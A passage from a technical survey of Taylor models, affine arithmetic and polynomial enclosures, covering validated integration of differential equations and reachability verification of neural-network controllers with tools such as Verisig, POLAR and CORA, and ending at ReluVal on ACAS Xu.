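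Simulating a few particles for 100 million turns can't prove that every particle stays inside. Berz and Hoffstätter instead change coordinates so that the motion in each pair of coordinates is almost a perfect circle, with a radius that changes very little per turn. If the change per turn never exceeds Δ, a particle that starts at radius a needs at least (b − a)/Δ turns to reach the wall at radius b. To guarantee 100 million turns, Δ must be at most a hundred-millionth of b − a.

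Δ is hard to bound over every possible starting point because it is the difference between two nearly equal radii, each given by a long polynomial, and ordinary intervals overestimate it badly. Berz and Hoffstätter used a specialised interval program to maximise Δ. The figure of 10⁻¹² for the accuracy of the map itself was still an estimate, whereas a remainder interval gives a guaranteed bound.

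### Integrating differential equations

Taylor models became best known for solving differential equations with guaranteed error bounds. Neher and colleagues explain the procedure with

u′ = v, v′ = u²,

where u starts in [0.95, 1.05] and v in [−1.05, −0.95]. They write the starting values as u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, with a and b in [−0.05, 0.05]. One time step has three parts:

1. The program computes a polynomial in a, b and time that approximately solves the equations. It inserts its current guess into the right-hand sides, integrates, and repeats until the terms up to the chosen order stop changing.
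2. It looks for remainder intervals that are wide enough to reproduce themselves. If inserting the polynomial plus these intervals into the right-hand sides and integrating gives a result inside the same enclosure, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true solution is inside too.
3. It sets the time to the end of the step.

With order 3 and a step of 0.1, this gives

u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b + [−0.00006, 0.00008].

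The next step starts from this model. Because a and b stay in the formula, it still describes how the current state depends on the initial one, including the nonlinear part of that dependence. The set of possible states can therefore be curved or even crescent-shaped, which no box or zonotope can represent.

The remainder, however, is an interval, so it is still subject to the wrapping effect. In the example it more than doubles in the second step. Berz had written of a "practical elimination of the wrapping effect", which Neumaier called unfounded. Over long times the method needs extra protection against wrapping, and Berz and Makino developed two kinds.

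*Shrink wrapping* enlarges the polynomial's range until it also covers the remainder, then resets the remainder to zero. For the pair 2 + 4a + a²/2 ± 0.2 and 1 + 3b + ab ± 0.1, with a and b in [−1, 1], multiplying all the non-constant coefficients by 1.1125 is enough to cover both remainders. The method has to invert the matrix of linear coefficients, so it fails when the set becomes very thin in one direction. Neumaier adds that after the first use, the variables no longer represent the initial conditions. Kühn's zonotope method also loses this link to the initial conditions, because it drops the noise symbols.

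*Preconditioning* writes the set as one Taylor model inserted into another. The outer model is a simple map, such as a rotation and scaling, and the program integrates only this model. The inner model holds the rest, including the accumulated remainder. A QR matrix factorisation gives a new rotation at every step, so the remainder is stored along axes that turn with the set.

Neher and colleagues compared the versions on three linear systems in three dimensions. Each coordinate started in [0.999, 1.001], and the table shows the bounds on the first coordinate at time 100:

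| System | No protection | Shrink wrapping | QR preconditioning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contraction | ±3.7 · 10²² | ±1.5 · 10¹¹¹ | [0.145, 0.148] |
| Rotation | ±7.9 · 10³⁶ | [1.492, 1.496] | [1.492, 1.496] |
| Both | ±9.2 · 10⁴³ | ±1.6 · 10¹⁰⁷ | [1.345, 1.349] |

AWA, an older interval program by Rudolf Lohner that also uses QR, computed the same bounds as those in the last column for all three systems. On the third system it took 516 steps, compared with 3,757 for the Taylor models. The polynomials give no advantage here because a linear system never makes the set curve.

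On the nonlinear example with v′ = u², AWA's boxes began to grow rapidly near time 2.8 and it stopped at 3.75, while Berz and Makino's software, COSY INFINITY, was still producing narrow curved sets at time 6. In *Rigorous Numerical Analysis with High-Order Taylor Models*, Hoefkens (2001) used shrink wrapping to follow the asteroid 1997 XF11 for ten years. According to Neumaier, AWA completed only a year of a much simpler orbit problem, and COSY was over 1,000 times slower on that problem but four orders of magnitude more accurate. After Makino tuned both programs, COSY's overestimation per revolution was about 1,000 times smaller than AWA's, but COSY took about 60 times as much computing time.

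### Narrow and wide boxes

Neumaier accepted these successes in his 2002 review but argued that Taylor models help only when the calculation involves a lot of cancellation and the box is narrow enough for the higher-order terms to be small. On a wide box, he wrote, Taylor models usually overestimate heavily and may do worse than plain interval arithmetic.

One of his own examples makes it possible to watch the gain disappear. The expression

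1/(1 + x) + 1/(1 − x) − 2/(1 − x²)

is always zero. For x in [−r, r], his formulas for a centered form and for Taylor models, together with direct interval evaluation, give these widths:

| r | Intervals | Centered form | Taylor model, order 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.081 | 0.0000042 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 34 | 16 |

At r = 0.1 the Taylor model is 100,000 times tighter than intervals, but at r = 0.9 it is less than twice as tight. The expression is undefined at x = ±1, and its Taylor series around 0 does not converge beyond those points.

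Which intervals count as wide therefore depends on the function. For Neumaier's other example, 1/(1 + x + 100x²), Taylor models already work poorly on [−0.1, 0.1]. The successive terms of the Taylor series reach 0.1, 0.99, 0.2, 0.97, 0.3 and 0.94, so each additional order adds width instead of accuracy. On the same interval, interval arithmetic gives [0.476, 1.112], close to the true range of [0.476, 1.003]. On [−0.01, 0.01] the terms shrink quickly and the Taylor model works well.

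The product of eˣ and cos x from the beginning of this section behaves the same way. On ±0.693, the order-2 Taylor model gives a range that is 0.87 too wide, while interval arithmetic gives one that is 0.46 too wide. On an interval ten times narrower, the excess is 0.0007 for the Taylor model and 0.0026 for interval arithmetic.

When little cancels, a high-order Taylor model tightens the bounds only slightly, even on narrow boxes. Neumaier evaluates 1/(1 − x) − 1/(2 − x), in which the changes in the two fractions only partly offset each other. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], interval arithmetic gives an enclosure 1.66 times as wide as the true range, a centered form gives one 1.15 times as wide, and a high-order Taylor model gives one 1.06 times as wide, so most users would settle for the centered form here.

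His claim about wide boxes thus holds up, and later users of Taylor models have reached similar conclusions. Althoff and colleagues write that intervals are tighter in "rather many cases". To bound functions over wider inputs than earlier comparisons had used, they added a mode to their toolbox CORA that runs several methods and intersects the results. In their tests, this was faster and more accurate than high-order Taylor models alone.

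### The priority dispute

Neumaier also questioned how new Taylor models were. He traced the idea to Oscar Lanford, around 1980, and said Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer documented it in detail in 1984. He believed Berz and Makino developed their version independently. In 2003, Makino and Berz replied that the earlier arithmetics were not Taylor methods and did not give high-order enclosures.

Lanford's *Computer-Assisted Proofs in Analysis* (1987) describes a computer-assisted proof that a functional equation from chaos theory has a solution. The unknown is a function, so he needed to calculate with sets of functions. He specified each set by lower and upper bounds on the Taylor coefficients up to a fixed order, plus one bound on the sum of the absolute values of all later coefficients. He wrote procedures for about ten operations, including products and compositions, and the program combined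 them. Each set is thus represented by a polynomial with a guaranteed error term, which the computer carries through the calculation step by step.

Lanford's method gives high-order enclosures for sums and products. His functions are defined on a fixed disc of radius 2.5 in the complex plane, and he needed only one good bound there, not a rate. Suppose someone runs the same arithmetic on discs of radius r and lets r shrink. Measured on such a disc, the coefficient of degree k shrinks like rᵏ. If the program keeps degrees up to n, the bound on the remainder starts out proportional to rⁿ⁺¹. In a product, every contribution to the new bound has degree n + 1 or more or contains an old bound, so the new bound is still of order rⁿ⁺¹. This is the same reasoning as for Berz and Makino's theorem, and it means the second part of their reply also fails for sums and products.

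They have a point about compositions. If a program inserts one function into the stored description of another, the outer function's error bound still covers that function's whole disc and doesn't shrink with the inner function's domain. The ready-made model of eˣ had this defect when the cosine was inserted into it, and its remainder would stay near ±0.5 even on the narrowest interval. Berz and Makino's rule for the exponential avoids the problem by expanding around the constant term each time. A program using Lanford's representation could do the same, but his lecture doesn't describe it.

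Lanford's error bound covers all the higher coefficients, so it limits a function's derivatives inside the disc as well as its values, but it requires the function to have a convergent Taylor series. A remainder interval limits only the function's values on a real box, but it works for functions with n + 1 derivatives.

The early arithmetics mostly served single proofs. *Verification methods*, a survey of the field, lists the 1984 work by Eckmann, Koch and Wittwer as a proof about area-preserving maps. They published details for two complex variables and left the extension to more variables to the reader. Kaucher had a version for any number of real variables in 1987, according to Neumaier, so Berz and Makino weren't the first to generalise it either. But Berz and Makino's implementation was efficient, included the standard functions and was free for academic use. Neher and colleagues, who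 had no part in the dispute, wrote in 2005 that to their knowledge the early packages had never circulated widely and were no longer available.

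## Taylor models and polynomial sets applied to neural networks

Taylor models need derivatives and a small number of inputs, and a typical image classifier has neither. The ReLU has no derivative at zero. On [−1, 3], expanding it around the midpoint, 1, gives the polynomial x at every order. The usual remainder formula uses the next derivative, which is zero wherever it exists, so a program that ignored the kink would compute a remainder of zero and conclude that ReLU(−1) = −1. Bounding ReLU(x) − x directly gives the sound remainder [0, 1], but raising the order doesn't narrow it. The Chebyshev line on the same interval has an error band 0.75 wide.

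The number of coefficients also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A polynomial of degree 4 in 5 inputs has up to 126 coefficients, which is manageable, but with the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, even degree 2 requires over 300,000. Each neuron needs its own polynomial, so a layer of 1,000 neurons would take about 2.5 gigabytes, whereas a linear form needs only 785 numbers per neuron.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

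Taylor models are practical for small networks that control a physical system, such as a car or a drone. At fixed intervals, the network reads the system's state and outputs a control value. Between readings, the control value stays constant and the state follows a differential equation. A verifier starts from a box of initial states and encloses every state the system can reach, to prove that the system arrives in a goal region or avoids an unsafe one. These systems rarely have more than a dozen state variables, and Taylor model integrators can already handle the differential equation.

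The verifier must also track how the control value depends on the state. Suppose the state x changes at rate u, and every half second a network sets u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), which equals −x. Each step halves the state, so if x starts in [−1, 1], it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. If the verifier keeps only the range [−1, 1] for u, it must include the case where x and u are both 1. Its range for the next state, x + u/2, is then [−1.5, 1.5], and after ten steps it grows to ±58. DeepZ's affine forms give u = −x ± 0.5, so the next state is x/2 ± 0.25 and the range after ten steps is ±0.056.

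The same thing happens on real benchmarks. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) tested a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons on a nonlinear system with two state variables. Enclosing the controller's output in an interval at each step made the computed sets grow uncontrollably within 25 steps. With a polynomial enclosure, *ReachNN* proved that the system reaches its goal after 35 steps. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides verifiers into those that enclose only the range of the reachable states and those that enclose the function from initial states to later ones.

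### Verisig and Verisig 2.0

The sigmoid and tanh are smooth, so Taylor's theorem applies to them, but *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and Alur, 2018) used differential equations instead. If s(t) = σ(tz), then s starts at 1/2, changes at the rate z·s(1 − s) and reaches σ(z) at t = 1. This turns the network into a system of differential equations, which an existing reachability tool can process together with the physical system. The method is slow because every neuron becomes another state variable. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues) describes a later version that replaces the differential equation with a Taylor series for the sigmoid and a bound on its worst-case error.

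The remainders still grew quickly from layer to layer. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Verisig 2.0* (2021), reduced this growth with Berz and Makino's two protections against wrapping, preconditioning and shrink wrapping. The program starts from a Taylor model of the network's inputs and processes each layer as follows:

1. It multiplies the models by the weights and adds the biases.
2. It factors the matrix of linear coefficients into a rotation and a triangular matrix, and sets aside everything except the rotation and the constant terms.
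3. It expands each neuron's activation function around the midpoint of the neuron's range and bounds the remainder with Taylor's theorem.
4. It inserts the part it had set aside into the result.

The last layer gives a Taylor model of the control value, which the program passes to Flow\*, a Taylor model integrator.

Verisig 2.0 uses a simpler form of shrink wrapping than Berz and Makino's. When the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1% of the model's range, the program replaces the model with a box around it, with one new variable per coordinate. Like converting an affine form to an interval and back, this discards every relation between the coordinates. Ivanov and colleagues write that they saw no loss of precision in their initial experiments. They cite Berz and Makino for both shrink wrapping and preconditioning. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) still cites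 the preconditioning paper alongside Verisig 2.0.

The largest of Ivanov and colleagues' ten benchmarks is a model racing car that steers by 21 laser distance measurements. Verisig took over 14 hours to verify it, and Verisig 2.0 took about one hour on a single core. They report speed-ups of up to 21 times over Verisig and 268 times over ReachNN\*, a GPU version of ReachNN, with Verisig 2.0 running on 40 cores. On one core, the speed-ups on the same two benchmarks are about 5 and 161 times.

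Taylor expansion itself limits the method's accuracy when a neuron's range is wide. For the sigmoid on [−2, 2], the order-2 polynomial is the tangent 0.5 + x/4, because the second derivative is zero at x = 0. Taylor's theorem bounds its error by 0.167, about six times the error of the Chebyshev line. A polynomial that fits the function over the whole interval can therefore be much better than one that matches its derivatives at the centre.

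### Bernstein polynomials

A Taylor model only has to enclose the function, so its polynomial need not come from a Taylor series. ReachNN and its successor POLAR use *Bernstein polynomials*, which require only the values of f at k + 1 equally spaced points of [l, u]:

p(x) = Σ f(l + i(u − l)/k) · (k choose i) · tⁱ(1 − t)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, where t = (x − l)/(u − l)

and i runs from 0 to k. This works for any continuous function, including the ReLU.

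ReachNN approximates the whole controller at once. It puts a box around the current states, evaluates the network at the grid points of that box and builds a Bernstein polynomial in all the state variables. To bound the error, it divides the box into small cells and compares the network with the polynomial at the centre of each cell. It bounds the error away from the centres using a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the network's output can change. ReachNN can handle networks that mix ReLU and tanh, which neither Verisig nor Sherlock, a verifier for ReLU controllers, could process.

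The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If L is 10, the box is 0.1 wide in each direction and the sampling may add at most 0.01 to the error, Huang and colleagues' formula gives about 20,000 cells for two state variables and 1.6 billion for four. Even with two variables, ReachNN took 3,184 seconds on a ReLU benchmark that Sherlock verified in 41 seconds.

*POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this growth by approximating one neuron at a time. Each activation function has a single input, so its polynomial has only k + 1 coefficients. POLAR then substitutes the neuron's Taylor model into this polynomial using ordinary Taylor model arithmetic. It cites Berz and Makino's 1998 paper on differential equations and their 2003 paper on Taylor models.

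For an unstable ReLU, the Bernstein polynomial never lies below the function, because the ReLU is convex, and the gap is largest at the kink, where it equals p(0). POLAR centres the band by using

p(x) − p(0)/2 ± p(0)/2.

At degree 1, p is the chord, and the formula becomes DeepZ's rule. Higher degrees narrow the band, but slowly. On [−1, 1] the errors are:

| Polynomial for the ReLU | Degree | Error |
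| --- | --- | --- |
| Bernstein, same as DeepZ | 1 | ±0.25 |
| Bernstein | 2 | ±0.125 |
| Bernstein | 4 | ±0.094 |
| Bernstein | 8 | ±0.068 |
| Best possible quadratic, x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16 | 2 | ±0.0625 |

The Bernstein error shrinks roughly with the square root of the degree, so a well-chosen quadratic beats degree 8.

Curved bounds also have an advantage that no pair of lines can match. In the small network from the earlier sections, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), verifiers that relax each ReLU separately could not get below y ≤ 3. That limit applies to convex enclosures, and the band around a quadratic is not convex. With degree-2 Bernstein polynomials, the upper edges of the two bands add up to

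((x1 + 2)² + x2²)/4,

which is at most 2.5. The lower bound is −0.75, compared with −1 for DeepZ and a true minimum of 0. In the feedback example with u = −x, the same polynomials give u = −x ± 0.25 and a range of ±0.009 after ten steps. Preserving the linear dependence had already reduced the range from ±58 to ±0.056.

For smooth activation functions, POLAR tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps whichever gives the smaller remainder after the input's Taylor model is inserted. The polynomial that approximates the activation function more closely may give the larger remainder, because its slope multiplies the input's existing remainder. In an example with two cubic approximations of the sigmoid, Huang and colleagues report final remainders of about ±0.047 and ±0.025. The first figure looks wrong, since the ordinary rules of Taylor model arithmetic give about ±0.026, which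 is still larger than the second remainder but only slightly.

### Remainders that keep their symbols

POLAR's other addition, "symbolic remainders", matters more on the benchmark for which Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately. In ordinary Taylor model arithmetic, the box of remainders wraps at every layer. POLAR instead stores the original box and the product of all the matrices applied to it, and computes an interval only at the end of the network. This makes the remainder a zonotope, so symbolic remainders serve the same purpose as affine arithmetic's noise symbols. Only the nonlinear terms still treat the remainder as an interval. The extra matrix products make the running time grow with the square of the number of layers.

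The test used a quadrotor with 12 state variables, six of them uncertain at the start, and a sigmoid controller with three layers of 64 neurons. When the starting intervals had radius 0.1 and the Taylor models had order 3, plain Taylor models enclosed the altitude after 50 steps with a remainder 0.0018 wide. Bernstein polynomials reduced this width only to 0.0017, whereas symbolic remainders reduced it to 0.00022.

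At the benchmark's full radius of 0.4, POLAR needed both techniques and took 1,271 seconds. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours on the first three steps, and its remainders reached 10¹⁵ at the fourth. POLAR also verified every other benchmark in the comparison, on average eight times as fast as the next-best tool. The largest speedup, a factor of 71, is less reliable because ReachNN\* ran out of memory on that benchmark and its time was measured on a different machine.

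### Polynomial zonotopes

A *polynomial zonotope* combines a polynomial with a zonotope in one set. Matthias Althoff introduced the idea in 2013 for dynamical systems, and Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, applied it to networks. One of their examples is

x = 4 + 2α1 + α2 + 2α1³α2 + β1, y = 4 + 2α2 + 2α1³α2,

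where all the symbols lie in [−1, 1]. The α symbols may appear in powers and products, and so describe curved shapes. The β symbols appear only linearly, like ordinary noise symbols, and hold the approximation errors.

The program takes such a set as input and works through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, it computes a range [l, u], chooses a quadratic approximation of the activation function on that range, applies it to the set and adds a new β symbol for the error. Squaring the set produces products containing β symbols. The program replaces each with a new β symbol, except that it replaces β² with 1/2 plus half of a new symbol, as affine arithmetic does to bound a square exactly. The output is a polynomial zonotope that encloses the network's possible outputs.

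For an unstable ReLU, Kochdumper and colleagues offer the quadratic

g(x) = u(x − l)²/(u − l)²,

which equals the degree-2 Bernstein polynomial when l = −u. On lopsided ranges it can be worse than a line. On [−1, 9] its error is ±0.93, against ±0.45 for the Chebyshev line. They therefore suggest computing several approximations and keeping the one with the smallest error. For sigmoid and tanh, they found that a quadratic fitted to ten sample points usually beat the Taylor expansion.

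Quadratic approximations quickly increase the number of terms in a polynomial set. Squaring a polynomial with 10 terms and adding its linear part can give 65 terms, and repeating this can give 2,210, or fewer if terms with equal powers are combined. The program has to merge small terms between layers or switch to linear approximations, which add no products.

Kochdumper and colleagues compared their times with those published for other tools. The table gives seconds on some of the smooth controllers:

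| Benchmark | Verisig | Verisig 2.0 | ReachNN\* | POLAR | Polynomial zonotopes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1, sigmoid | failed | 49 | 69 | 23 | 2 |
| B3, sigmoid | 98 | 47 | 130 | 37 | 3 |
| B5, sigmoid | 1,063 | 196 | 31 | 25 | 2 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 136 | 83 | 13,402 | 30 | 1 |
| Cruise control, tanh | failed | 1,512 | failed | 312 | 2 |

Their table swaps the two Verisig times for B5, so the ones here come from the Verisig 2.0 paper. POLAR's time for TORA, a cart with a rotating weight, comes from the POLAR paper. The tools ran on different machines, but that can't explain a 150-fold difference in time on cruise control. But polynomial zonotopes failed on one small tanh benchmark, B2, which POLAR verified in 3 seconds.

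Kochdumper and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the β symbols, which prevent the rapid remainder growth they observed in Taylor models. They cite Makino and Berz's 2003 paper for Taylor model arithmetic. In the POLAR-Express paper, Wang and colleagues object that polynomial zonotopes enclose only ranges, because their symbols don't stand for the initial state. But the set of states and the set of control values share the same α symbols at each step, and Kochdumper and colleagues preserve this link when they combine the sets. This link was missing in the feedback example when the interval ±58 appeared.

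Wang and colleagues also compared seven tools, including CORA, which implements polynomial zonotopes, and found POLAR-Express the fastest and tightest. Both groups found their own method the best, so results from tools run on the same machine are more useful.

### The 2026 competition

The ARCH workshop runs an annual comparison of verifiers for neural network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's edition, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. Neither Verisig nor POLAR took part. Three of the tools solve the differential equations with high-order methods but treat the network differently:

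- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network too.
- CROWN-Reach uses the linear bounds of CROWN and α-CROWN for the network and combines them symbolically with Taylor models from Flow\*.
- JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the physical system. Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2022), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, developed its method for converting between the two, because a simple conversion loses dependencies at every control step.

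If a proof fails, a tool can split the box of initial states and verify each part. The table shows the times in seconds, with the number of boxes in brackets where the report gives it:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | no verdict | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
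| Robot navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 (640) | not verified |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 (25) | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | no verdict |

The quadrotor is the clearest success for polynomial sets. CORA was over 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach, and JuliaReach could prove the property only for starting intervals of radius 0.004 instead of 0.4. Covering the full six-dimensional box with pieces of that size would take 10¹² runs. But linear bounds with splitting did better on the double pendulum and on the navigation controller with standard training, where CORA also had to split. The tools differ in how they enclose the differential equation, so not all of these differences come from the network bounds.

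The fourth tool, immrax, took 0.12 seconds on cruise control and 0.04 seconds on TORA with a sigmoid controller. But it solves a different problem because it assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. This assumption changes the result on a single pendulum, where immrax found a violation while the other three tools proved the original version safe.

No tool solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, whose speed limit is a nonlinear function of position. CORA verified a cart that balances a pole, but only after reducing each starting interval to 40% of its length. The controllers remain small, with at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues found that the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries and reduced its time on the double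 pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### When a higher order pays

POLAR's quadrotor test varied the order while leaving the network unchanged. With both of POLAR's techniques switched on, the remainder widths and times for the altitude were:

| Starting radius | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.00012, 231 s | 0.000065, 251 s | 0.000062, 270 s |
| 0.1 | 0.0011, 289 s | 0.00022, 287 s | 0.00019, 304 s |
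| 0.2 | failed | 0.0016, 394 s | 0.00081, 396 s |
| 0.4 | failed | failed | 0.037, 1,271 s |

Order 4 is almost no better than order 3 for the smallest box, but it is the only one of the three orders that works for the largest. Higher orders take little extra time here, partly because tighter sets make the later steps easier.

For smooth activation functions, a rough calculation shows why the number of uncertain inputs matters. The error of a good linear enclosure shrinks with the square of the box width, and that of an order-4 Taylor model with the fifth power. To make the error 100 times smaller, linear bounds need boxes 10 times narrower in every direction, while order 4 needs boxes only 2.5 times narrower:

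| Uncertain inputs | Boxes, linear | Boxes, order 4 | Coefficients per polynomial, linear | Coefficients per polynomial, order 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 250 | 7 | 210 |

With two inputs, the extra work of multiplying polynomials cancels the small saving, and a GPU can process many linear boxes at once. With six inputs, order 4 does much better. This fits the competition results, since the quadrotor has a sigmoid controller and six uncertain inputs, while the navigation task has ReLUs in its hidden layers and two uncertain inputs.

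Raising the degree of the polynomial reduces the error at a ReLU's kink only by a constant factor, whereas splitting can remove the error by making the ReLU stable. Kochdumper and colleagues combined the two approaches on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. They used quadratic approximations in the first two layers and linear ones in the rest, and split the input box where necessary. This took 0.16 to 0.43 seconds on the five problems they chose. Their method was the fastest on one problem, but nnenum, a verifier specialised in ReLU networks, was two to six times as fast on the other four.

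## What tighter enclosures save when the input region is split

If a bound is too loose to settle a question, a program can divide the input region and bound each part separately. Computer graphics programs and network verifiers both do this with the same loop:

1. Bound the function on a box.
2. If the bound settles the question for that box, stop there.
3. Otherwise halve the box and repeat on both halves.

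The running time is the number of boxes multiplied by the time per box. An affine form takes longer to compute than an interval, so using one is faster overall only if it reduces the number of boxes by a larger factor than it increases the time per box.

### The 1993 quadtree test

Comba and Stolfi used the loop to locate the curve F(x, y) = 0 in the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2], where

F(x, y) = x² + y² + xy − (xy)²/2 − 1/4.

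The curve consists of an oval around the centre and an arc in each of two opposite corners. If the computed range of F on a box excludes 0, the curve can't enter that box and the program discards it. Otherwise the program keeps halving the box until it reaches cells of side 1/8, which it retains. The square contains 1,024 such cells, and the curve enters 66 of them.

| Method | Evaluations of F | Cells kept | Empty cells among them |
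| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval arithmetic | 847 | 246 | 180 |
| Affine arithmetic | 451 | 70 | 4 |

Interval arithmetic did little better than testing every small cell directly, which would take 1,024 evaluations, because its bounds can be too wide to rule out an empty cell. For example, F lies between 0.154 and 0.223 on the cell with x in [0.75, 0.875] and y in [−0.875, −0.75], so the cell is empty. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.184, 0.561], which includes 0, while affine arithmetic with the quick product rule gives [0.138, 0.247], which does not.

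Comba and Stolfi give no running times for this test. They argue that affine arithmetic is usually worth the extra computation in ray tracing, where each empty cell kept by mistake can lead to thousands of useless intersection tests.

### How the number of boxes grows

Stolfi and de Figueiredo distinguish two ways of using affine arithmetic in such a loop. The simple way evaluates the function with affine forms and converts each result to an interval. With n inputs, if intervals overestimate the range by a factor σ, this can reduce the number of evaluations by a factor of about σⁿ. The better way keeps the affine forms, so each piece of the function's graph lies in a zonotope instead of a box. Enclosing the function to within a tolerance δ then requires on the order of δ^(−n/2) pieces, compared with δ^(−n) for intervals.

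The function x(10 − x) on [3, 5] shows where the square root comes from. On a piece of width w, interval arithmetic gives a range of height 10w. The exact range is lower, but its height is still roughly the slope times w. A parallelogram can follow the slope, so only the curvature adds to its vertical thickness, which is w²/4 if the program bounds the quadratic term exactly. These are the numbers of pieces needed to keep every height or thickness within the tolerance:

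| Tolerance | Interval arithmetic | Exact ranges | Parallelograms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 400 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 100 |

The column for exact ranges shows the best possible result for any method that converts its results to intervals. The function rises by 4 on [3, 5], and each box can cover only 0.01 or 0.0001 of that rise.

A verifier usually has an easier task than enclosing the whole graph thinly, because it needs only a range that doesn't cross a limit. How far the computed range extends beyond the true one therefore matters most. As x(10 − x) showed earlier, interval arithmetic reduces this excess in proportion to the width of the input interval, while affine arithmetic reduces it with the square of the width, even if the program converts the final affine form to an interval.

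The difference matters most where the function comes close to the limit. A program searching for the minimum of a smooth function that grows with the square of the distance from its minimiser can discard a box of width w only if the function has risen there by more than the excess. With intervals, the excess is proportional to w, so boxes remain out to a distance of about √w, and their number in each direction grows like 1/√w as w shrinks. If the excess is proportional to w², boxes remain only out to a distance proportional to w, and their number stays about the same as w shrinks. Neumaier calls the build-up of boxes near the minimiser the cluster effect and credits the analysis to Kearfott and Du.

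Even with a quadratic excess, the number of surviving boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Neumaier disputed the claim by Hoefkens and colleagues that Taylor models "offer a cure for the dimensionality curse". He cited initial tests by Kearfott and Arazyan in which Taylor models sometimes helped but delayed the exponential growth very little.

### Why ReLUs weaken the gain

For a smooth activation function, the best parallelogram has a vertical thickness of at most Mw²/8, where w is the width of the neuron's input range and M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative on that range. For an unstable ReLU with input range [l, u], the vertical thickness is −lu/(u − l). This is at most a quarter of the range's width, and it shrinks only in proportion to that width until the ReLU becomes stable.

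In a ReLU network, all the error of an affine enclosure thus comes from boxes that contain a kink. With n inputs, the kink of a neuron is a surface of dimension n − 1. To reduce the gap to δ, the boxes along that surface need a width proportional to δ, and covering it takes on the order of δ^(−(n−1)) of them if n is at least 2. Away from the kinks, large boxes are enough. For a fixed function or network, making the tolerance ten times smaller then multiplies the number of boxes by roughly these factors:

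| Inputs | Intervals | Affine forms, smooth function | Affine forms, ReLU network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 316 | 10,000 |

By this count, the kinks require no extra splitting when there are two inputs. With five inputs, affine forms save one factor of ten over intervals, whereas for a smooth function they would save two and a half factors of ten. Splitting on the sign of a neuron's input avoids the problem for that neuron, because the cut follows the kink exactly.

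### Splitting the small network

The network y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) is an example of the slow improvement. Splitting its input box in half at x1 = 0 narrows the input range of both ReLUs from [−2, 2] to [−2, 1] in the left half and [−1, 2] in the right half. Both ReLUs remain unstable, and their gaps fall from 1 to 2/3.

| Method | Whole box | Left half | Right half | Both halves together |
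| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intervals | [0, 4] | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [0, 4] |
| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | [−2/3, 4/3] | [0, 8/3] | [−2/3, 8/3] |
| Two lines, as in DeepPoly | [0, 3] | [0, 4/3] | [0, 8/3] | [0, 8/3] |
| True range | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

On the right half, for example, the upper edges of the two parallelograms are 2/3 · (z1 + 1) and 2/3 · (z2 + 1), where z1 and z2 are the inputs of the ReLUs. Since z1 + z2 = 2·x1, their sum is 4/3 · (x1 + 1), which is at most 8/3.

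Halving x1 doesn't improve the interval bound because the right half still contains both (1, 1), where the first ReLU reaches 2, and (1, −1), where the second does. Halving x2 separates these corners, and interval arithmetic then gives the range [0, 3]. Zonotopes give [−1, 8/3] after the same cut, which is worse than their result from halving x1. The best input to halve therefore depends on the enclosure as well as the network.

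A linear bound can also show where to split the input region. Suppose we want to prove y ≤ 2.5. On the whole box, the zonotope gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which proves the property wherever x1 ≤ 0.5. Evaluating the zonotope again on the remaining strip, with x1 in [0.5, 1], gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This proof takes two evaluations, whereas repeatedly halving x1 takes five.

Comba and Stolfi had a similar idea in 1993 for finding where a ray meets a surface. On a short piece of the ray, the coefficient of the input's noise symbol approximates the function's slope, so the program can estimate where the root lies without computing a derivative.

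### ReluVal and ACAS Xu

ReluVal applied the loop to the 45 networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs score the possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

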